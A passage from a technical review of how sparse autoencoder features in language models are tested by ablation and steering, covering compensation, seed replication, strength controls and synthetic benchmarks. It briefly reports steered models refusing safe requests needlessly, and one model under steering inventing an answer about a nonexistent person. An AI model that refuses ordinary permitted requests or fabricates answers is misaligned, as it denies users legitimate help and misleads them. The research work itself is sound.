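| Prompt-based tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |
| City facts, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| City facts, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| City facts, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

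(A feature selected for several tasks counts once for each. A few features with other patterns are left out.)

Only three of the 239 cases from prompt-based tasks had a single consistent direction, as did 25 of the 10,632 city features. The effects of city features were more often confined to a few dimensions, but even then they usually involved several directions. Removing a feature for France might raise the probability of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

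A feature can matter to a behaviour even if it changes the logits of different words on different prompts. A researcher who tracks a single word, or averages the logit changes over all prompts, could conclude that a copying feature does almost nothing. They might find a very consistent effect if they instead measured the probability of whichever word the prompt calls for. A feature whose effects are diffuse across the vocabulary may therefore still have a predictable role in the task.

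The results may also be diffuse because the analysis includes any effect larger than numerical zero and rescales them all to the same length, so tiny, erratic effects count as much as large ones. The group removals show that each set mattered, but not that every feature in it did. All the results come from one model and one layer, and most of the prompt-based cases fell into the undefined category, which gives little information about their effects.

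### When other parts of the model compensate

Backup components, described earlier, can hide the effect of removing a feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* summarises other ways the rest of the model compensates. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, some attention heads normally oppose that name, and they oppose it less when researchers disable the heads that promote it. Normalisation layers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size, so when one contribution disappears, the remaining ones become relatively larger.

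Compensation can even happen within the layer that researchers changed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests features tied to a single token in eight combinations of model and SAE. Setting these features to zero made their token less likely in all eight. But in the Llama Scope SAEs, other features in the same layer often kept the token near its previous rank among the layer's predictions. Removing features in late layers did 13 to 30 times as much damage as removing them in early layers. A feature in an early layer may therefore look unimportant because many later layers can compensate for its removal.

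*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups directly by removing the main components first, then measuring which of the remaining ones have become more important. Only a test like this can detect a backup that does nothing in the intact model.

Removing one feature may also change little because other features already carry the same information. An SAE may split one concept over several features, and the model may hold the same information at several tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The paper used steering instead, which still works when other features carry the same information.

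*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of many units sharing a function, though it studies units in a specially designed network layer instead of SAE features. Removing one unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the loss by less than 0.001. Removing the direction that many units shared did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. If removing one feature has no effect, it is therefore worth removing related features together before concluding that the concept is unimportant.

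### When removal breaks a cancellation

Removing a feature can also make it look much more important than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify one cause as the few extremely large activation values that many language models produce. These values can make a single direction in a middle layer account for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance, depending on the model.

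An SAE could represent this dominant direction, $v$, with one feature. It could also use two features that each point partly along $v$ and partly in opposite directions along some unrelated $u$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If the model's activity is 10 along $v$ and $\theta$ is 60°, giving each feature an activation of 10 rebuilds it exactly:

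$$10\,d_1 + 10\,d_2 = (5v + 8.7u) + (5v - 8.7u) = 10v$$

Removing $d_1$ leaves $5v - 8.7u$. This halves the activity along $v$ but also adds a large amount along $-u$, where there was none. The resulting damage is weak evidence about whether the model needed anything that $d_1$ represents. Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't help, because the subtraction is the same.

Real SAEs seem to do this with dozens of features. Removing one feature from GPT-2 could raise perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 17%. In each of four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 features whose removal did the most damage and removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This still caused 88% to 100% of the average damage, so most of the damage came from upsetting the balance between features.

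These features also depend on chance. An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a "seed", and it can divide up the dominant direction in many equally good ways. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs from different seeds, an average of 47 of the 50 features that looked most important had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

The severity of the problem depends on the model and the type of SAE. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match. ReLU SAEs that penalise large activations, like the one described at the start of this report, had matches for at least 95% in every model tested, because using two opposed features requires larger activations than using one.

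For an existing SAE, the simplest fix is to leave out features that point even slightly along the dominant direction. This excluded at most 4% of active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. In GPT-2, removing one of the new top 50 raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

The corrected ranking was also better for finding features linked to a particular behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and swapped their values to make the model change between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when another noun did. This never worked with the original ranking, but with the corrected one it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates are still low for such a simple behaviour.

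### Repeating a removal with another SAE

If a feature appears in only one SAE training run, the result of removing it may reflect that SAE more than the model. Comparing decoder directions doesn't fully check for this, because two features can have the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing the features.

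The experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are image encoders and not language models. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and paired each sampled feature with its closest match in every other SAE. If removing the feature changes the encoder's output by $\delta$, and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

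with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a match that had the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 |
| --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 70% |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches between trained features. The agreement is therefore real where it occurs, but whether most features pass depends heavily on the setting.

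Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. If the second SAE had divided a feature among several others, removing the right combination should have reproduced its effect. Li tried combinations of up to eight features and then weighted sums of them all, but even the weighted sums raised the pass rates by only about two percentage points.

These percentages may not hold for language models, and Li measured changes in the whole output rather than in any particular behaviour. But anyone who claims that a language model's behaviour depends on a certain feature could run the same check by training a second SAE and repeating the removal. Li could also screen pairs without running the rest of the encoder, because comparing what the two features added at the edited layer predicted the result for about 99% of pairs.

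## Amplifying a feature and measuring what changes

Removing a feature changes the model only where the feature was active. Steering can also activate a feature where it was inactive, so it is the most direct test of what the feature can do.

### The steering formula

If $x$ is the residual stream at one token and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, steering replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

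The number $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive value amplifies the feature, and a negative value pushes in the opposite direction. If $d_i$ has length 1, the added vector has length $|\alpha|$.

Studies differ in how they set $\alpha$ and in which tokens they steer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used values between 400 and 550, about twice the norm of the residual stream. They added the vector at the last token of a person's or film's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, set $\alpha$ to the feature's average activation on examples where the model did well, and steered only while the model wrote its answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered the whole prompt and lists this as a limitation because it may change how the model processes the user's question.

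Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, changed the feature's activation $a_i$ instead:

$$\tilde a_i = a_i + s\, a_{\max}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active feature at that point, and $s$ is the steering factor. At $s = 10$, the steered feature becomes at least ten times as active as any other. The rest of the model then ran on the SAE's reconstruction, so a fair unsteered baseline would use the reconstruction too.

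Unlike ablation, steering with a negative $\alpha$ subtracts a fixed amount everywhere, even where the feature is off. This can push the model into a state that the feature could never produce, because the feature's activation can't fall below zero.

### Strength, coherence and sign

Too much steering in any direction will damage a model. Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet with factors from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

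Cho and colleagues scaled a set of features meant to make Gemma-2-2B refuse harmful requests. They measured refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on the safe requests in XSTest, which tests for needless refusals.

| Strength (1 = default) | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
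| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The table shows that, at the default strength, refusals rose by 14 percentage points on harmful requests and by almost 20 on safe ones. The features therefore seem to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, whereas Cho and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect "targeted safety improvement, not indiscriminate refusal".

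At double strength the refusals almost disappeared, which the researchers attribute to the model collapsing. Anyone who tested only that strength might have concluded that these features suppress refusal. A coherence check should catch such a collapse, but MMLU accuracy fell by only about two points, probably because multiple-choice answers are too short for errors to build up much. The check therefore needs to use the same kind of output as the behaviour, which means grading the fluency of paragraphs if the behaviour appears in paragraphs.

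Testing several strengths also shows whether the effect grows steadily before the damage begins. Audits of commercial models have found effects that instead change sign as the strength rises.

Steering in both directions helps to separate a real effect from damage to the model. If a feature promotes a behaviour, adding it should make the behaviour more common and subtracting it should make it rarer. If both make it rarer, the most likely explanation is that both are damaging the model. The test also shows whether a feature increases or decreases a behaviour, which may not be clear from its label. When Anthropic steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10%.

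Cho and colleagues subtracted the features most strongly associated with wrong answers, one from each layer. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 14% to 0.66%. These features predicted errors, but subtracting them did not fix the errors.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Steering with random features or directions shows how much effect any intervention of that size would have. In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, steering with one selected feature per layer raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, while steering with the same number of random features cut it to 6.3%, far below chance. This is good evidence that the selection mattered. But random steering damaged the model so badly that outperforming it is easy, so the comparison gives little evidence about why the selected features helped.

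The opposite problem is a control that does almost nothing. Later layers may barely respond to a random direction, even if it is as long as the feature's. The feature would then have a larger effect on the behaviour simply because it had a larger effect on everything. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore recommends matching interventions by how much they change the model's output on text unrelated to the target behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, $p$, and after it, $p'$:

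$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the predictions, summed over every token in the vocabulary. Two interventions with the same KL divergence may therefore make different tokens more likely.

*SteerCheck* also examines a stricter control for steering directions built from pairs of contrasting examples. To make this control, researchers swap the two labels in randomly chosen pairs and rebuild the direction. The rebuilt direction can keep much of the original, so the control may still contain the concept it is supposed to lack.

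The choice of what to match can change a study's conclusions. One SAE dictionary can rebuild the same activations from different sets of feature values. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the values given by the SAE's encoder and a second set, refitted to rebuild the activations at least as well. With each set, they swapped a group of features between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are".

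On 304 inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the swap using the encoder's values changed the model's preferred answer 175 times. When the researchers rescaled the refitted swap to the same length, it missed 11 of those changes and produced one new one. When they rescaled it to the same KL divergence, it gave the same outcome as the encoder-value swap on all 304 inputs. Most of the mismatch under length matching therefore came from unequal strength, but a researcher who matched only by length would have attributed it to a difference in what the features do under the two sets of values.

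That comparison somewhat favours KL matching, because the KL divergence includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", the two words being tested. When those words were left out of the calculation, the refitted swap missed two of the changes. KL matching isn't always best. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Zhang and colleagues studied one-word answers, and longer steered text may behave differently.

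### What a feature can do and what it did

Successful steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour at the tested strength and in the tested contexts, which is the third of the five claims set out earlier. Steering does not show that the feature produces the behaviour in ordinary use, because the feature may usually be inactive when the behaviour occurs.

Suppose that steering with a feature raises a model's refusal rate from 5% to 100%, but the feature is active in only 2% of the refusals the model gives without steering. Removing the feature could prevent at most 2% of those refusals, so the other 98% must have other causes.

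Even where the feature is active, it may be too weak to affect the model's behaviour. Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream vector puts the model in a state it is unlikely to reach by itself. Researchers need the removal tests described earlier to show that ordinary behaviour depended on the feature.

Failed steering is also weak evidence that a feature has no causal role. The researcher may have steered the wrong tokens or used the wrong strength, or the feature may work only in combination with others. A test at only one strength, like the earlier one on supposed reasoning features, can easily miss an effect.

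### Input features and output features

Researchers usually choose a feature to steer by reading the text on which it is active. Arad and colleagues tested whether this method finds features that change the output. They used two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. They found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits.

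The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. For each of up to 100 sentences that activate the feature, take the token where it is most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $\ell$ is the list of 20, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steered with $s = 10$. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and computed

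$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference that steering makes:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

For example, if the best listed token has a probability near zero before steering and ranks first with a probability of 0.8 afterwards, the output score is about 0.8.

In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

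Few individual features scored high on both measures. A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

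The few features that scored high on both were less useful for steering than their output scores suggested. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. These features tended to promote words that often accompany their top word, which suggests the model was responding as though that word had already appeared in the text.

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered features on 50 neutral openings and counted how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 without selection and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. Selection also helped among late-layer features alone, where the average started at about 0.8, so depth alone does not explain the effect.

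This test is partly circular, since both the score and the count depend on the same list of tokens. It shows that a score from one word of output on one prompt predicts the count in longer outputs on other prompts, but not that the feature promotes a concept such as honesty, which a short list of words can't represent.

### The AxBench results

A better test is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero, and an incoherent answer can't score well just by expressing the concept.

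The original study found that steering with SAE features worked less well than much simpler methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using 1,000 concept-feature pairs, with features from layers 20 and 31. They used five instructions to choose each feature's strength and five others to score it.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
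| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, chosen by ROC-AUC, as *AxBench* reported | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |

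Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their selected features with the scores reported in *AxBench*. Their own SAE scores were already higher than those before any selection, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the grading was unstable. Selecting features by output score raised the result by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 relative to their own unselected features, so most of the apparent gain at layer 31 did not come from selection.

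The comparison with other methods also gives the selected SAE features an advantage, because their average covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' averages include every concept. Some of the dropped concepts may be hard for any method. In this comparison, the selected features scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached about 87% of its score at layer 20. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked far better than any of these methods.

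The ROC-AUC row directly tests contrastive ranking, which uses labelled examples to choose each concept's feature. Features chosen this way steered no better than those chosen the ordinary way.

### Readable features and useful features

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each for interpretability and steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. To score steering, they used the *AxBench* method on 100 features per SAE.

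The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the densest. Because each score is an average for a whole SAE, these results don't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an uninterpretable one in the same SAE.

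Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, their measure is

$$C_k = -\frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}$$

A lower value means higher confidence. They used $k = 1$, so only the most likely token counts. If amplifying a feature raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They selected features that caused large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure reflects only how strongly the feature affects the prediction, not which tokens it promotes.

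| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that this improved steering by an average of 52.52% compared with the output score. The averages in the table imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs, which gives a lot of weight to SAEs that started with low scores. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which tends to inflate the result. They used the same subset size for the output score, though a different size might have worked better for it.

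After selection, interpretability no longer predicted an SAE's percentage improvement in steering score (correlation −0.07). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is widest among the best steering features. But a large percentage improvement doesn't imply a high final score, since an SAE that steers well from the start has less room to improve. The result therefore doesn't show that the best steering features are hard to interpret.

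### Features that redirect attention

Output scores based on token lists can miss features that affect the output indirectly. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. A feature that changes a query or key changes which tokens the head attends to. Its effect on the next word then depends on the information at those tokens, so no fixed list of tokens would describe it.

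Liu and Deng looked for such features using only the model's weights. For each head in the layer after the SAE, they passed every feature's decoder direction through the head's query weights to get $q_i$ and through its key weights to get $k_i$. The score for feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at an earlier one is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query or key. They converted these scores into simulated shares of attention. If a feature gave more than 95% of its attention in some head to just ten other features, they called it a query specialist. If the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average, they called it a key hub.

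They confirmed the predictions by ablation, not steering. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention far more than removing another feature that was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. The median ratio between the two changes was 43 to 2,161 for query specialists, depending on the model and layer, and 9 to 37 for key hubs. These tests used only the prompts on which each feature was most active. A change in one head's attention also may not change the model's output.

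Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens by Liu and Deng's criteria. That share depends on their thresholds, but it was lowest in the middle layers, where the attention scores were highest. This may explain why Arad and colleagues' middle-layer features scored low on both input and output. Arad and colleagues also used a neutral prompt only a few words long, so a feature that redirects attention had few tokens to redirect it to.

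### When activity found the right features

Ferrando and colleagues studied how a model determines whether it has enough information to answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on the last token of unknown names than of known ones. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens and, to find a general feature, chose the one whose lowest score across the four subjects was highest. This feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". A matching feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

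The features came from an ordinary contrastive ranking, but steering showed that they had large effects. On 100 questions about unknown names, amplifying the "unknown" feature made the 2B chat model decline to answer almost every time. It could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous player. Amplifying the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. They found similar but weaker effects of the "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

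They also tested whether the model's usual refusals depended on the "unknown" direction. They edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along it, and refusals fell substantially. This supports a stronger claim than steering does, because it concerns refusals the model would have given without intervention. However, the edit also blocks what other features contribute along that direction, so it tests the direction more than the feature itself.

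Ferrando and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. These heads normally attend more to known names. Amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and amplifying the "known" feature increased it. The tokens that such a feature promotes would therefore only partly explain how it works.

CorrSteer takes a similar approach on a larger scale. It generates answers, correlates each feature's highest activation with whether the answer was good, and picks the most strongly correlated feature in each layer. One version then tests the features by steering and keeps only those that improve results. The share kept is a rough measure of how often correlation finds a feature with a useful effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues kept 27 of 31 features for refusing harmful requests, 24 for MMLU and only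 5 for MMLU-Pro. Some features with no real effect would pass by luck, so the true shares are probably lower.

Steering may work for reasons other than those the feature labels suggest. In one run, CorrSteer raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%. Forcing the unsteered model to answer with one of the letters A to D raised it to 55.4%, so about three quarters of the gain could have come from giving validly formatted answers more often. To rule this out, the researchers dropped every feature whose label concerned punctuation or formatting and still kept 89% of the average gain. But the labels describe the text that activates a feature, so a feature labelled "medical research" might still make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

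The refusal results raise a similar doubt. According to the project page for *CorrSteer* (2025), steering a base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.7% to 17.9%. But one of the refusals, to a request about stealing uranium, began "I don't know. I'm not a nuclear physicist", which looks more like a claim of ignorance than a refusal for safety reasons.

The success of these two methods doesn't contradict the *AxBench* result, because they chose features differently. Ferrando and colleagues required a feature to work across four subjects, and CorrSteer measured features while the model was answering rather than reading. Jørgensen and Hansen also came close to LoRA's score on *AxBench* after selecting and labelling features using labelled data. Knowing when a feature is active can evidently help researchers find features to steer, if they choose the examples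 well.

### Side effects that the label did not predict

Anthropic's October 2024 bias study was an early warning about relying on feature labels. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet by reading the text that activated them, then measured how each one affected several kinds of bias. Many of the intended effects appeared. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often, and steering with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced those choices by 47%.

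The side effects were much harder to predict. The "gender bias awareness" feature increased the score for age bias by 13%, more than it increased the score for gender bias. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration, so a reader of its examples would not have expected it to have the larger effect.

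Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be linked inside the model. The two views also often appear together in training text, so pushing a model towards one may push it towards the other. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the researchers estimated the results from ten answers per question. Researchers can find such side effects only by testing behaviours not covered by a feature's label, as Anthropic did by running every evaluation on all 29 features.

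## Tests with known answers and random controls

Suppose a feature ranks first for deception, but removing it changes nothing. The top-ranked feature may be the wrong one, or the dictionary may have no feature for deception. Researchers can't easily tell which is the case in a real model, because nobody knows its true features.

Researchers can get around this by building artificial activations from features they chose, training an SAE on them, and checking whether it finds those features. They can also weaken an SAE on purpose, for example by fixing half of it at random values, and see whether its test scores fall.

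### How correlated features merge during training

Training an SAE requires choosing how many features may be active on a typical token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that if this number is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to be active together. The resulting dictionary is wrong, a problem the earlier theorem on cues did not cover because it took the dictionary as given.

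Their smallest example has five true features, at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. Feature 0 tends to be active alongside each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE allowed two active features on average learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started a second SAE with the correct directions but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. During training, its entries for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to be off while the others were on, each entry gained a negative component of it.

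An invented example shows why. Suppose feature 0 is active 80% of the time when feature 1 is, and never otherwise, and both have strength 1. The SAE can afford only one active entry. If that entry is the true direction $v_1$, the SAE misses feature 0 in 80% of cases, for an average squared error of 0.8. If the entry is $v_1 + c\,v_0$, the error is

$$0.8\,(1-c)^2 + 0.2\,c^2$$

This is lowest at $c = 0.8$, where it equals 0.16. The mixed entry is wrong, but it cuts the error by four fifths.

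The same thing happened in a model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73 when limited to five active features, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions under the same limit. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Too low a limit damaged every feature, and raising it later in training did not fully repair them. Too high a limit also caused mixing but left many features intact.

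Mixing features can make causal tests misleading, as well as rankings. Suppose feature 0 makes a model refuse, while feature 1 represents chemistry and has no effect on refusals. An SAE entry that mixes the two will be active on chemistry, and steering with it will produce refusals, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that chemistry causes refusals.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the decoder directions overlap, since mixed entries overlap more. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below roughly 200 active features, and SAEs near that point also did best at probing. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The researchers acknowledge that overlap is more useful for detecting when the limit on active features is clearly too low than for finding the right limit.

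### Larger artificial models

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled this approach up to 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is.

The researchers trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 entries each and treated every entry as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best kind had an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately. Stronger correlations between features made the SAEs reconstruct the activations better but detect the features slightly worse.

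Every concept here is a direction by construction, so the common excuse that real models may not store concepts as directions can't explain these results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore blame the design and training of SAEs. Part of the shortfall comes from giving the SAE a quarter as many entries as there are features, but they chose this size because they think an SAE for a language model always has too few.

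*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found much worse recovery in a more crowded test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. (Five of the six authors also worked on ReasonScore, the reasoning-feature score described earlier.) When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. A dictionary with a respectable reconstruction score could therefore lack a rare feature that a behaviour depends on.

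The two teams got different results on which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from general to specific, came last of the four designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka SAEs first among the designs they tried, which did not include TopK. The teams measured recovery differently, so tests on artificial data haven't established which SAE to use.

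### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A feature for positive sentiment might split into features for praise, good news and gratitude. Each is active in only some of the relevant examples, so a contrastive ranking may place them all below a feature for some common cue.

Feature absorption, mentioned earlier as a reason for missed paraphrases, happens when one concept implies another. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an SAE could activate both a "dog" feature and a "golden retriever" feature. Because training penalises active features, the SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "dog" direction to the "golden retriever" entry and activating only that feature. Removing the "dog" feature then leaves the model's information about golden retrievers in place.

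### Four concepts that increasingly occur together

*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses real language models but artificial text. The researchers generated 382,884 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sets of sentences in which the correlation between two labels, such as "science" and "positive", increased from one set to the next.

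Most methods, including classifiers trained with labels, recovered the concepts less well once the correlation passed 0.5, though these classifiers still did best. Individual SAE features mostly responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, a clear case of splitting. A classifier kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten of a concept's features.

So far the features look well separated. The researchers then steered with the feature that had the highest attribution for each label, at five times its maximum activation, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. If $\Delta_j(i)$ is the change in the log-probability of label $j$ when steering the feature for label $i$, the feature's selectivity is

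$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_j(i)|}$$

where the sum runs over the labels of the other concepts. With almost uncorrelated training text, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, depending on the model and SAE. A value of 0.25 means that the side effects together were four times as large as the intended effect. (There are several other labels, so on average each single side effect was smaller than the intended one.) A few features were much more selective.

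Raising the correlation to 0.9 barely changed this pattern, so merging during training can't be the main cause of these side effects. They may arise in the later layers, which can respond to one direction in several ways. The steering was also strong, and weaker steering might be more selective.

The side effects were at least predictable. When the researchers steered with two features at once, the result was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 or more. So the features can be separate, in that they don't interfere with each other, even though each one changes several concepts.

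### Features that track something without affecting it

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew. One language consists of arithmetic written with the operator first, so the model must track how many more expressions are needed. One SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed, so it looks like part of a counter.

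They set this feature to zero, to its maximum and to minus its maximum. In the four examples they show, which needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, the model wrote the right number every time. They also found a feature that was active only on adjectives in a simple version of English. Changing it had almost no visible effect on the model's mix of words or its grammar.

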